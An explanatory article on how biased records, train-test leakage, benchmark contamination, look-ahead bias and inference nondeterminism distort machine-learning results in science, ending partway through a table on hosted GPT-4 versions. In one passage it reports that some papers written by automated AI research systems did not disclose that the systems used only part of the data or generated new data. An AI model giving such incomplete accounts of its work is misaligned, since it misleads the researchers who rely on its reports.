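chance of a recorded tornado = chance of a tornado × chance that someone reports it

Suppose a town region and a country region have similar storms and 100 tornadoes each, but people report 90 of the town's and 30 of the country's. A model trained on these reports that knows each storm's location would predict 90 and 30, which is too few in both regions. If its developers scaled the predictions up to the true total of 200, it would predict 150 in the town region and 50 in the country. McGovern, Ebert-Uphoff and colleagues (2021), in *The Need for Ethical, Responsible, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence for Environmental Sciences*, expected over-prediction in towns and under-prediction in the country, but did not measure it. Under-reporting alone does not seem enough to cause over-prediction in towns unless something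 else, such as rescaling or resampling, raises the overall level of predictions.

Re-running the code for a model trained on people's hail reports would give the same predictions, and another year of reports would appear to confirm them because it would have the same gaps. A different kind of data can reveal the problem. *Assessing the Impact of Biased Target Variables on Machine Learning Models* (2025) compared models trained on people's reports with models trained on hail sizes estimated from radar. The best model for predicting reports was trained on reports, so choosing a model by its score on reports would favour one that had learned their gaps. Yet even that model scored better against the radar estimates than against reports. The study attributes this mainly to hail at night, which radar captures better than people do. If nobody was awake to report the hail, a correct prediction can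 count as a false alarm.

Radar is not a fully reliable reference either. According to McGovern and colleagues, radar-based estimates are known to over-predict hail, and the 2025 study does not establish which source is closer to the truth. Combining the two sources did not significantly improve the models, perhaps because the sources' errors do not cancel out.

Some researchers use a coarser map to reduce the problem. *Generative ensemble deep learning severe weather prediction from a deterministic convection-allowing model* (2023) uses storm reports for both training and testing, but assigns them to an 80-km grid to create some "tolerance" for population bias. This probably helps around a city, where one cell includes both well-observed and poorly observed land, but it would help much less on the plains, where a whole cell may have few observers.

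### One catalyst in four laboratories

Observers can also introduce bias by measuring the same thing differently. In a study *Nature Catalysis* published on July 31, 2026, four US laboratories tested the same rhodium-based catalyst, which turns carbon dioxide into carbon monoxide as a step towards making fuel. The groups were at SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory, Stanford, Penn State and the University of California, Santa Barbara. *For AI to drive science discoveries, highly reproducible data is key* (Zandonella, 2026) describes the design as a round robin, in which every laboratory runs the same tests under protocols agreed in advance.

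The laboratories nevertheless obtained different amounts of carbon monoxide and of methane, an unwanted by-product. Zandonella gives no figures for the spread but reports that it surprised the researchers. They traced it to a few causes, and one of the largest was how hard each group shook or stirred the mixture. After they standardised their methods further, the results began to look more consistent. The team recommended more uniform reactor designs, operating protocols and experimental conditions.

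Robert Rioux, a co-author quoted in Penn State's *Variations between labs can misinform scientific AI models, team reports* (2026), expects the data for AI models to come from multiple sources. A model could learn the average of four datasets with different outcomes, which might be good enough for some purposes, so Zandonella's statement that a computer could not learn from them seems too strong. The greater danger is that laboratories with different methods also test different catalysts. Suppose vigorous stirring raises output, and a laboratory that stirs vigorously tests mostly rhodium catalysts while one that stirs gently tests mostly nickel ones. A model trained on the pooled results, with no record of the stirring, would wrongly attribute the effect of stirring to rhodium.

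More measurements from one laboratory would not fix this. With n measurements from each of L laboratories, the chemists' formula for spread within and between laboratories gives the variance of the overall average:

variance = s_L²/L + s_r²/(nL)

If the spread within a laboratory, s_r, is 1 and the spread between laboratories, s_L, is 3, the average of 100 measurements from one laboratory has a standard error of about 3.0. Splitting the 100 measurements equally among four laboratories halves the standard error to about 1.5.

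Re-running the model's code or taking new measurements in the same laboratory would therefore not expose the bias. The same test in another laboratory would expose a disagreement, so in this case new data of the same kind can be enough to reveal the problem. Finding the cause requires a further experiment, such as deliberately varying the stirring. A round robin tests the same catalyst in every laboratory, so modellers can also use its results to estimate each laboratory's offset, although the offset may differ for other catalysts.

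A team could avoid the pooling problem by taking all its data from one source. *Importance of consistent and well-dispersed catalyst datasets for machine learning* (2026) reports that a model could relate composition to performance using methane conversion data that a single researcher had measured with consistent equipment. But such a dataset includes that laboratory's offset, and a team can't estimate the offset from the dataset alone. Standardisation has the same weakness, because four laboratories that all stir too gently will agree on the wrong result. *Toward Standardization in CO2 Electrolysis*, which describes a round robin in a related field, calls for reference materials as well as standard protocols. A laboratory could test a material with known performance to estimate its reactor's offset, just as someone can check a bathroom scale with a certified weight.

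### Species that dominate the protein databases

Protein language models learn from large databases of protein sequences by predicting amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. Researchers use the models' scores to judge how natural a sequence is, and often to estimate roughly whether a mutation will damage a protein or a new design will work.

The sequences in protein databases are far from a random sample of life. *Fast and accurate multivariate Gaussian modeling of protein families* (2014) gives three reasons: species are related to each other, biologists sequence many strains of the same species, and they do not choose species at random. *Protein language models are biased by unequal sequence sampling across the tree of life* (Ding and Steinhardt, 2024) argues that these models favour the species that are over-represented in the databases. Researchers who keep only the highest-scoring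 designs may therefore drift towards the proteins of well-studied organisms, even when they need an unusual property found in a rare microbe.

Bigot, Bhasin and colleagues (2026), in *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models*, studied how the ESM family of models represents viral proteins, which are scarce in the training data. They found that the models' internal representations line up along an axis from well-modelled cellular proteins, through viral ones, to shuffled and random sequences. A model can therefore represent a working viral protein somewhat like noise. Larger models reduced this problem by shortening the axis, but by different amounts for different viral families. The representations still contained enough information to distinguish viral proteins from others, so a poor score does not mean that the model has learned nothing about them. Scarce data may not be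 the only cause, since some viral proteins may also be harder to predict.

Re-running a protein model or testing it on more sequences from the same databases would give the same skewed scores. Comparing scores between groups of organisms can reveal a gap without new data, as Bigot and colleagues' work shows, but only for groups that someone has sequenced. To find out whether low-scoring proteins work worse, researchers need a different kind of data, such as laboratory measurements of stability or activity.

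### What reweighting can correct

If researchers know how likely each case was to enter the record, they can give the less likely cases more weight:

weight = 1 / chance of entering the record

In the tornado example, each report from the town region counts as 1/0.9 and each report from the country as 1/0.3. The weighted totals are then both 100, which is correct. However, researchers rarely know the reporting rates. If a county has ten reports, they can't tell from the count alone whether it had ten tornadoes and people reported all of them, or forty and people reported a quarter. Potvin and colleagues get round this by assuming that people report every tornado where the population is dense enough. Their 90% interval for the overall reporting rate, 42% to 48%, depends on that assumption. If people in cities also miss some tornadoes, the true rate is lower than they estimate.

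A known reporting rate is of limited use when it is very small. Suppose 1,000 tornadoes occur and people report each one independently. With a reporting rate of 50%, the weighted estimate of the total has a standard error of about 32. With a rate of 1%, there are only about ten reports, each counting as a hundred tornadoes, and the standard error is about 315. Reweighting also requires the reported cases to resemble the missing ones. If people in the country report only daytime tornadoes, reweighting will multiply the daytime cases and add none at night. It also leaves unreported tornadoes labelled "non-tornadic" in the training data.

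*Fast and accurate multivariate Gaussian modeling of protein families* reweights protein sequences using what it describes as a generalisation of removing repeated sequences. Suppose a protein family has 90 nearly identical sequences from strains of one bacterium and ten distinct sequences from other species. If the 90 count together as one, the bacterium's share falls from 90% to 1/11, or about 9%. The paper claims only that reweighting partially removes the bias. No reweighting can raise the share of a species that nobody has sequenced above zero.

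### New sampling has gaps of its own

When data are missing because nobody made the observations, the only real remedy is to make them. Canada's Northern Tornadoes Project does this with satellite images. The project's *New NTP tool for AI-assisted satellite review* describes a neural network that compares images from consecutive Augusts in squares about 150 metres wide and flags changes that look like wind damage to trees. Researchers then inspect the flagged areas, which saves much of the roughly 300 person-hours that a fully manual search takes.

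In 2025 the project scanned more than 3 million square kilometres of forest. Western University (2026) reports a final count of 116 tornadoes and quotes the project's director, David Sills, as saying that the search turned a "seemingly quiet year" into a moderately busy one. A model trained only on eyewitness reports would have learned that many of the places where these tornadoes struck had none.

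The new data have a different bias, because the search covers only land with trees. The tool filters out water, towns and most roads, and it cannot find a tornado that crosses bare farmland. It also measures strength poorly. According to the Northern Tornadoes Project's *New pre-2024 tornadoes following satellite review*, researchers do not typically rate forest damage seen by satellite below 1 or above 2 on the enhanced Fujita scale. A model trained on both reports and satellite finds might predict more tornadoes in forests than in grassland only because the evidence from forests is better.

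Adding data can make a sample less representative. McGovern and colleagues compared the US Environmental Protection Agency's network of just over 1,100 air-quality sensors, which are spread fairly evenly, with more than 5,500 low-cost PurpleAir sensors. The PurpleAir sensors are mostly in areas that are whiter and richer than the national average. A model trained on data from both networks would learn mainly from those areas unless its developers corrected for the imbalance.

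Researchers can also fill gaps with synthetic data, for example by training a model to estimate radar images from satellite images and using it where there is no radar. But McGovern and colleagues warn that a model trained only on US data will not generalise well worldwide. Researchers also have the least real radar data to check these estimates against in the places that need them most.

### Dataset documentation

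Users can at least learn from documentation which gaps remain. McGovern and colleagues observed in 2021 that environmental science had no standard way to record a dataset's shortcomings and share that record with the data. They also pointed out that a dataset may be fine for one purpose and biased for another, so useful documentation has to describe the collection method and the uses the data suits.

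*Forecast lead time and the timing of crew deployment* (2026), a study of weather-driven power outages, shows how much such a description can matter. Utilities that seldom file reports tend to file them during incidents, so the recorded rate of outage events rises from 1.3% in the quarter of the data with the most complete reporting to 4.6% in the quarter with the sparsest. Missing outage reports therefore make some counties look worse than they are, whereas missing tornado reports make rural areas look safer. A user who knew only that data were missing might correct in the wrong direction. The study recommends comparing predictions only between counties with similar reporting.

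Users also have to read the documentation. ERA5, a popular reconstruction of past weather, comes with a list of known problems. McGovern and colleagues have found that AI developers who work without specialists in the field are often unaware of these problems and treat the dataset as the truth. These developers may then overrate a model that has only learned to match ERA5.

Even careful documentation cannot make up for missing measurements. *TailWeather* (2026), a global dataset of locally rare weather for training forecasting models, warns that every label inherits ERA5's biases. The dataset uses ERA5 values at six-hour intervals on a grid with cells about 28 km wide at the equator, and most tornadoes are far smaller and shorter-lived. The documentation therefore rules out using the dataset for tornadoes or hail. This should stop a careful researcher from training a tornado model on it,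 but they will still need tornado records from another source.

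## Leakage between training and test data

Biased records affect what a model learns. Researchers can also make mistakes when they test the model, which can make a useless model look excellent.

A model can score well on the cases it learned from by memorising them, so researchers fit it on a training set and score it on a separate test set. When data are scarce, they often use k-fold cross-validation. They split the data into k equal parts, called folds (ten, for example), and test the model on each fold in turn after training it on the others. The average score estimates how well the model would do on new cases of the same kind.

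Testing a model works only if the test cases are new to it. Leakage occurs when a model receives information in training or testing that it would not have in real use. It usually causes an upward statistical bias in the measured accuracy, even if every record in the dataset is correct.

### A 3% error rate from random numbers

*The Elements of Statistical Learning*, a textbook by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, describes an example with 50 people in two equal classes, such as ill and healthy, and 5,000 measurements of each person that are only random numbers. Any classifier would be wrong half the time on new people. Suppose a researcher picks the 100 measurements that correlate best with the classes across all 50 people, and only then cross-validates a classifier that uses those 100. The textbook reports an average error of 3% for a classifier that gives each person the class of the most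 similar person in the training folds. The course slides *Cross-validation and the Bootstrap* use the same numbers with logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the measurements into a probability, and give an error of zero.

With 50 people, the correlation between a random measurement and the classes has a standard deviation of about 1/√49, or 0.14. Among 5,000 such correlations, the strongest 2% lie beyond about ±0.33 by chance alone. The researcher chose the predictors using all 50 people, including those later set aside for testing, so these chance correlations tend to appear in each test fold too.

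The remedy is to repeat the selection in every round without the test fold. Stanford University's *K-fold cross-validation* shows that this brings the estimated error back to nearly 50% in a similar simulation with 200 people and 1,000 random "genes".

The slides also describe a 2002 study in which van 't Veer and colleagues examined 78 breast cancer patients and chose, from about 4,900 genes, the 70 that correlated best with the patients' outcomes. If an analyst compares the resulting predictor with ordinary clinical measures on the same 78 patients, a poor prognosis from the predictor appears to multiply the odds of a poor outcome by about 60. If each patient's prediction comes from a rule built without that patient, the figure is about 5, so the genes still seem informative, but much less so.

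### Eight types of leakage

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, sort leakage into eight types in three groups.

| Group | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training and test data not cleanly separated | No test set | A researcher scores a model on the cases it learned from |
| | Pre-processing on both sets | A researcher copies rare cases to balance the data and then splits them, so copies of one case land on both sides |
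| | Feature selection on both sets | A researcher uses all the patients to choose the most predictive genes |
| | Duplicates | A pooled collection contains the same X-ray twice, once on each side of the split |
| Illegitimate features | Predictors that give away the answer | A model predicts high blood pressure from whether the patient takes drugs for it |
| Test data unlike the cases the claim is about | Temporal leakage | A model learns from 2015 data and "predicts" events in 2010 |
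| | Related training and test cases | Tissue images from one patient appear on both sides, although the claim is about new patients |
| | Sampling bias in the test set | A study of autism diagnosis leaves out borderline cases, which are often the hardest |

Software could find many of the duplicates, but recognising some other types of leakage requires knowledge of the subject. Drug records would be a legitimate predictor if the aim were to find patients whose diagnosis was missing from a database. Having images of the same patient in both the training and test data would be acceptable if doctors planned to use the model only on patients already in the training data.

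The last type is leakage only in a broad sense. When a study drops borderline cases, the test becomes too easy, but the model receives no information about the test answers. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that earlier authors did not count this as leakage, but include it because it also leads researchers to overestimate performance. It could equally be called data bias in the test set, as with the pneumonia models that did well only at familiar hospitals.

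### How many studies leak

Leakage is an old problem, and science is particularly prone to it. In a prediction competition, the organisers withhold the test answers. A scientist usually has the whole dataset from the start and can easily use the test cases by accident while building a model.

In a 2023 survey, Kapoor and Narayanan found 22 reviews of errors in machine-learning research, all of which described leakage. The reviews covered 17 fields and identified 294 affected papers. When Kapoor and Narayanan last updated the count on their Princeton University website, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, in May 2024, it had reached 648 papers in 30 fields, drawn from 41 reviews.

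These figures do not give an overall rate of leakage, because Kapoor and Narayanan looked for papers that reported errors, so the fields they found are not a random sample. The share of papers with problems also varies widely. Reviewers found them in 156 of 171 papers on predicting court decisions and similar legal tasks, but in 18 of 122 papers in one review of brain imaging. Most reviewers read only the papers and not the code, so they probably missed some errors. Van de Mortel and van Wingen (2025) found procedures consistent with leakage in 45% of the MRI studies in a meta-analysis, according to *scicode-lint* (2026), a paper on a tool for finding such errors in scientific code.

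A paper's conclusion may still be correct despite a leak. Checking it requires correcting the error and repeating the analysis, which few of the reviewers did.

### Civil war prediction

Kapoor and Narayanan did this for research on civil war. Political scientists try to predict civil wars from facts such as a country's income, poverty rate and form of government. They traditionally used logistic regression, but several papers claimed that more complex models did much better. These included random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, and AdaBoost, which trains a series of simple models, each with more weight on the cases that earlier ones got wrong.

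Kapoor and Narayanan's search for papers published between January 2016 and May 2021 returned 124 results. Of these, 12 predicted civil war, used separate training and test data, and shared their complete code and data. Kapoor and Narayanan found errors in four of the 12, the only four that claimed complex models were better than logistic regression. All four had appeared in top-ten journals in political science or international relations.

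The table compares the best complex model with the best logistic regression in each paper. Kapoor and Narayanan re-ran each analysis with its error and again after correcting it. The first three rows give the AUC, which is the chance that a model ranks a random war case above a random peaceful one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The last row gives accuracy, the share of correct predictions.

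| Paper | Main source of leakage | Complex model | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues | Filled in missing values in the training and test data together | 0.95 → 0.64 | 0.83 → 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood | Reused Muchlinski and colleagues' filled-in data | 0.91 → 0.75 | 0.77 → 0.79 |
| Wang | Reused the same data | 0.94 → 0.82 | 0.80 → 0.81 |
| Kaufman, Kraft and Sen | Used predictors that were proxies for civil war | 0.990 → 0.974 | 0.987 → 0.972 |

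After correction, logistic regression did slightly better in the first two papers and almost as well in the other two. Wang had also mixed years between training and test data. When Kapoor and Narayanan trained the models on years before 1988 and tested them on later ones, AdaBoost's AUC fell to 0.77, while the best logistic regression model had an AUC of 0.80.

The error in the first paper was hard to see. Over 95% of the values in Muchlinski and colleagues' test set were missing, and 70 of the 90 predictors had no values there. The team filled the gaps with software that estimates missing values from the other columns. One of those columns recorded whether a war had started, so the estimates contained information about the outcome the model was meant to predict. For example, the original values for agricultural exports as a share of a country's economy overlapped considerably between war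 and peace, but the filled-in values did not overlap at all.

This helped random forests more than logistic regression. The filled-in values for peaceful cases were concentrated in a narrow range, which a random forest can learn to recognise. In a logistic regression with one coefficient per predictor, the predicted risk can only move in one direction as a predictor increases, so the model cannot single out a range in the middle.

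Kapoor and Narayanan confirmed the mechanism in a simulation. They created 1,000 war cases and 1,000 peace cases with a single predictor, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 1 for war and 0 for peace. The best possible rule for such data is right about 69% of the time. They then deleted some of the values and filled them in with Muchlinski and colleagues' method. Measured accuracy rose as they deleted more values, even though deleting data cannot make prediction easier.

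The fourth paper's predictors included other measures of civil war. The paper also predicted whether a war was under way, not whether one would start. Wars often last for years, so repeating the previous year's outcome gives the right prediction 97.5% of the time. None of the corrected models did better than that. The paper had compared its models with a much weaker rule, always predicting peace, which is right 86.1% of the time.

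These corrections refute the four papers' evidence, but they do not show that complex models can never help predict civil war. Kapoor and Narayanan caution that a test set with 95% of its values missing is a poor measure of performance even without leakage. Samples in this field are also small. In one of the papers without leakage, the test data contained only 11 outbreaks of war, and the best model's AUC of 0.85 had a 95% interval from 0.66 to 0.95. Nine of the 12 papers reported no significance tests or margins of error when comparing models.

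### Which leaks inflate scores most

Some leaks are much worse than others. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) ran correct and leaky versions of the same analysis on 2,047 public datasets with yes-or-no outcomes and measured the difference in AUC.

| Leak | Average rise in AUC |
|---|---|
| Rescaling or similar pre-processing on all the data | 0.005 at most |
| Stopping training when the test score is best | 0.008 |
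| Choosing predictors on all the data, when there are many predictors per case | 0.018 |
| Splitting dated records at random, when conditions really change over time | 0.023 |
| Choosing among model settings by test score | 0.040 |
| Reporting the best of ten random seeds | 0.045 |

A random seed is a number that fixes the random choices in an analysis. The gain from picking the best seed is due to luck. It disappears in datasets of about 5,000 cases or more, but the median dataset had only about 1,900. Duplicates could inflate scores more than anything in the table, by over 0.07 in extreme settings, and the effect was largest for flexible models that can memorise individual cases.

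Roth concludes that textbooks give too much attention to rescaling and too little to selection. This seems right for ordinary tables of data, but averages are a poor guide to a particular study. Filling in missing values, another pre-processing step, raised a random forest's AUC by about 0.3 in the civil war data, because so many values were missing and the software used the outcomes to fill them in. The figure for dated records comes from only 14 datasets, and Roth did not test images or text.

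### When the test is in the training text

A researcher who uses a language model can split a dataset correctly and still have leakage, because the developer may already have trained the model on the test answers. AI researchers call this contamination. Benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions for AI models, are especially vulnerable because people publish and discuss them online.

If a model has memorised the answers to a share m of the questions and would get a share a of the others right, then:

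measured accuracy = m + (1 − m) × a

If a model has memorised a fraction m = 0.2 of the test questions and answers a fraction a = 0.7 of the others correctly, its measured accuracy is 0.76. A newer model that has memorised 40% of the questions but is no better at answering new ones will score 0.82.

Outsiders usually cannot search a model's training text, so they look for signs of memorisation in its answers. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) reports that Golchin and Surdeanu prompted models to complete benchmark questions and found that memorisation was pervasive. Memorisation can also affect an AI analyst if its training text included published findings from the dataset it is analysing.

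### Look-ahead bias in economic forecasts

Economists call their version of this problem look-ahead bias. They often use a backtest to find out whether a language model can forecast share prices. They show the model an old headline, ask whether the share price will rise, and compare the answer with what happened. But the model's training data may already include reports of what happened.

On July 28, 2020, Kodak announced a $765 million US government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares rose by about 318% during the next day's trading. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) gave Llama-3.3-70B, whose training data runs to December 2023, only the company's name, its stock symbol and the date of the rise. They asked the model whether the price had gone up or down and allowed it to answer "unknown". It gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999.

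They turned this question into a general test. For each company and date, they add the probabilities of the two definite answers:

lookahead propensity = P(up) + P(down)

A value near 1 means that the model commits to an answer, and a value near 0 means that it answers "unknown". They then fit a regression:

outcome = a + b × forecast + c × propensity + d × (forecast × propensity) + error

If d is positive, forecasts are more accurate where the model appears to have memorized the outcome, which suggests that some of its accuracy comes from memorization.

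For headlines from the period covered by the training data, a one-step improvement in the model's forecast, such as from neutral to positive, was associated with a 0.21% higher return the next day. This effect was 0.067 percentage points, or about a third, larger when the propensity was one standard deviation higher. The corresponding increase was about 12% when the model forecast companies' capital spending from transcripts of their calls with investors, and the evidence was weaker (t = 2.01).

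Alternatively, the model's recall may be best for famous companies, whose news may also be easier to interpret. Gao and colleagues respond that d was no longer significant for dates after the training data ended. This result offers limited support, because the propensity falls almost to zero after that point, leaving little variation from which to estimate d. The answers to the question without a headline are more convincing evidence, because they predicted returns by themselves (t = 3.53). The test also requires access to the model's answer probabilities, which some developers do not provide.

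### Keeping the future out of a forecast

The simplest remedy, telling the model to ignore everything after a certain date, does not work reliably. According to Gao and colleagues, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu showed in 2025 that models often repeat past economic figures almost exactly, even when researchers hide identifying details or tell them to respect the date. Models may also be unable to identify which facts came after the date. *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) cites a Federal Reserve study in which models recalled the publication dates of economic statistics only roughly, sometimes missing by several days.

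Another option is to train models only on text from before the forecast date. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes twelve such models, one for each year from 2013 to 2024. It compared stock forecasts made with and without this safeguard and found significant look-ahead bias. But training so many models is expensive, and each has only 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns), compared with 70 billion in the Llama model. Economists therefore cannot use them to learn how well a much larger model forecasts.

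The safest test uses events that happen after the developer releases the model. *Fake Date Tests* (2026) recommends using the release date as the cutoff, not the advertised end of the training data, because models often contain information about later events. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* goes further and collects forecasts of US economic statistics before the government publishes them. The model cannot have memorised the answers, but researchers have to wait for data. A year of monthly inflation figures provides only 12 results, and by then the developer may have replaced the model.

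Memory can also make forecasts worse. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) tested models on 100 past events from Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events. Models remembered entertainment best and often misremembered politics and weather. One model recalled a change at the top of a music chart but got the date wrong. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) found that confident false memories were linked to larger forecasting errors than missing memories were. Testing a model on past events can therefore overstate its skill on events it remembers well and understate its skill on others.

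### Which checks expose a leak

Re-running a study that has leakage usually reproduces its results. Muchlinski and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.94 for their random forest, and Kapoor and Narayanan got 0.95 from the shared materials. Two earlier critiques had prompted Muchlinski and colleagues to revise their code, but neither had noticed the leakage, which remained in the new version. Kapoor and Narayanan call such results irreproducible because their definition of reproducibility requires a correct analysis, whereas the National Academies' definition would make the result reproducible even though it is wrong.

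A robustness check exposes a leak only if it changes the step that causes it. Colaresi and Mahmood, and later Wang, reused the data in which Muchlinski and colleagues had filled in missing values. They used different models and also got AUCs above 0.9. Their results were not independent support for the original paper, though they might have looked like it, because they shared its error.

New data are a better test if they match the conditions of real use. A random forest trained on the civil war data with filled-in values would do worse on real records from later years. But a model that predicts high blood pressure from drug records would still pass a test at a second hospital that records those drugs, and would fail only when doctors used it on patients without a diagnosis.

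Researchers can also check for leakage with a test whose highest expected score is known. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) did this for AI systems that carry out whole research projects. It randomly changed 20% or 30% of the labels, so that even a perfect rule would score only about 80% or 70% on the test data. A score well above that would be a warning sign of leakage. One system, The AI Scientist v2, showed none of the types of leakage that the study had defined in advance. But the study found other faults that inflated scores, and some of the AI-written papers did not disclose that the systems had used only part of the data or had generated new data.

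Researchers can take other precautions before they see a model's score. *bioLeak* (Korkmaz, 2026) describes software that splits data to suit repeated measurements and dated records, and fits each pre-processing step on the training folds only. Researchers can also document their precautions, for example in Kapoor and Narayanan's model info sheets or the REFORMS checklist.

A model can score lower on new data even when no test data leaked into its training. In 2019 Recht and colleagues collected a new test set for ImageNet, a popular image-recognition benchmark, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. Roth attributes this drop to years of researchers reusing the old test set. Recht and colleagues thought the new images were slightly harder, since the models that did best on the old test generally did best on the new one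 too.

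## Why the same model and prompt can give different outputs

A researcher who gives a language model the same prompt twice may get different results. The software that runs the model usually adds randomness on purpose, and rounding errors can change the output even without it. The company that hosts the model may also alter or withdraw it. Randomness during training affects every kind of predictor, not just language models.

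### Sampling and temperature

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. If token i has the score z_i and the temperature is T, then:

probability of token i = exp(z_i/T) / sum of exp(z_j/T) over all tokens j

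Suppose only two tokens have any real chance and one scores 1 point higher than the other.

| Temperature | Probability of the higher-scoring token |
|---|---|
| 2 | 62% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 99.995% |

A temperature of zero would mean dividing by zero, so the software instead picks the highest-scoring token every time, which is called greedy decoding.

Small chances of picking a token other than the top one add up over a long text. If the top token has a probability of 99% at every step, a text of 100 tokens will consist entirely of top tokens only about 37% of the time. One unusual token can also change everything after it, because the model calculates each new score from the text so far.

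To get the same text again, researchers can fix the random seed, so that the software makes the same random draws, or set the temperature to zero, so that it makes none. Neither method produces the same text every time.

### Why temperature zero is not enough

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round the result of each addition. The order of the additions can therefore change the answer:

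(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, 0.1 is too small to alter 10²⁰ at the available precision, so it disappears. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, gives this example and a less extreme one. In the second, summing four numbers and their negatives in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals, all extremely close to the correct answer of zero.

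Language models usually run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that split a calculation among many cores. The software that generates text normally avoids additions whose order depends on which core finishes first. Thinking Machines repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result each time. It found that the unpredictable order in which cores finish is not why language models' outputs vary, contrary to a common explanation.

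The order in which numbers are added depends on how many requests the server is handling. Servers process requests in batches, and the software divides up the work differently for large and small batches. Suppose each request requires the sum of 100 numbers. If there are 500 requests, each core can work through whole sums by itself. If there is only one request, most cores would otherwise be idle, so the software may split the sum into five groups of 20 and then add the five subtotals, which changes the rounding.

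The system is deterministic if the complete batch of requests counts as its input, because the same batch will give the same outputs. But the same prompt may give a different output in a different batch, and a user cannot see or control how many other people are using the server.

These rounding differences are tiny and change the text only when two tokens are almost tied. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between the two highest token scores at 2.6 million points in texts from three fairly small models. The top token was usually far ahead, but at about 1% of points the gap was less than 0.1. At a temperature of 1, a gap that small would make the top token at most about 11% more likely than its rival. Moving a model to a different type of GPU typically shifted the gap by about 0.06,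 enough to reverse some of these near-ties.

Long texts contain many chances for a reversal. If each token has a 1-in-1,000 chance of changing, a text of 1,000 tokens has a 63% chance of at least one change.

### Eighty texts from one prompt

Thinking Machines gave Qwen3-235B, a large model that anyone can download, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. The responses, each 1,000 tokens long, included 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times.

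All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Both are correct, so outputs can differ in wording without differing in accuracy. But if a researcher had asked for a one-word label, and "positive" and "negative" had been almost equally likely, the same kind of variation could have changed the data.

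The researchers then replaced the relevant parts of the software with versions that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. All 1,000 runs gave the same text.

The fix made the software slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, the standard software took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests on one GPU. The first version of the fix took 55 seconds and an improved version took 42, about 60% longer than the standard software. The researchers had not put much effort into speed, so better engineering could probably make the fix faster. Only whoever runs the server can install it, so it does not help researchers whose provider has not installed it.

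### Precision and hardware

Results that don't depend on batch size can still differ between types of GPU. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested four models at a temperature of zero on 12 hardware configurations, which combined two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes.

The largest effect was on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. On AIME'24, a set of only 30 competition mathematics problems, its accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 configurations, or less than three problems. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 1 point. The two models that do not write long reasoning varied by less than 2 points on AIME'24, presumably in part because shorter answers contain fewer tokens that rounding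 errors could change.

Much of the variation came from the number format. Most models run in a 16-bit format called BF16, which keeps so few digits that it stores 1.00012 as 1. When Yuan and colleagues used the 32-bit format FP32, the standard deviation fell to zero on AIME'24 for the model that had varied by 9 points, and stayed below 1 point in all their other tests. But FP32 doubles the memory and time a model needs. Their compromise, LayerCast, stores a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) in BF16 but calculates in FP32. It needs about a third less memory than FP32 throughout.

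LayerCast makes changes rare, but each type of GPU still adds numbers in its own order. In September 2026 Cooper and colleagues published ReproFuse, a method that uses a fixed order. They compared three methods on three types of Nvidia GPU, using three models and four tests.

| Method | Problems with different texts on at least two GPU types |
|---|---|
| Ordinary BF16 | 31% to 100%, depending on the model and test |
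| LayerCast | 0% to 0.51% |
| ReproFuse | 0% in 11 of the 12 combinations, 0.08% in the other |

ReproFuse applies to a model's linear layers, the matrix multiplications that make up most of its work. It uses only operations whose rounding follows a published standard, in an order that depends only on the sizes of the matrices. With this method, the linear layers gave identical results on all three types of GPU. The remaining 0.08% was a single problem, where one token changed because another part of the model, attention, still used ordinary code. The final answer to that problem was the same on all three.

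ReproFuse ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast. But it does not use tensor cores, the specialised circuits that provide much of the speed of modern AI chips, so it ran most layers faster on the L40S than on the H100, whose main advantage is its tensor cores. Laboratories that need exact results on different machines may accept this inefficient use of an expensive chip.

Cooper and colleagues also found that a change in the prompt had caused an apparent hardware effect. The standard template for Llama 3.2 inserts the date into each prompt, so tests that ran past midnight used two different prompts. This made up to 37.6% of problems appear to depend on the type of GPU. A researcher who saved only the question, and not the full text sent to the model, could easily have missed the change.

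### Hosted models that change under the same name

Users of a hosted model do not control the server, and often they cannot control the exact version of the model either. Companies often offer dated versions, called snapshots, as well as general names such as "GPT-4", which can refer to different snapshots at different times.

In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) tested how much the model version matters. They re-implemented a published method for detecting hate speech in posts on X about the COVID-19 pandemic, the attack on the US Capitol and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The original study's stated model was GPT-4, so they ran the method with two GPT-4 snapshots and GPT-4.1, a later model with a similar name.

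| Version | Accuracy | Hateful posts that it flagged | Flagged posts that were hateful | All posts that it flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-0613 | 88.7% | 82.1% | 87.1% | 35% |
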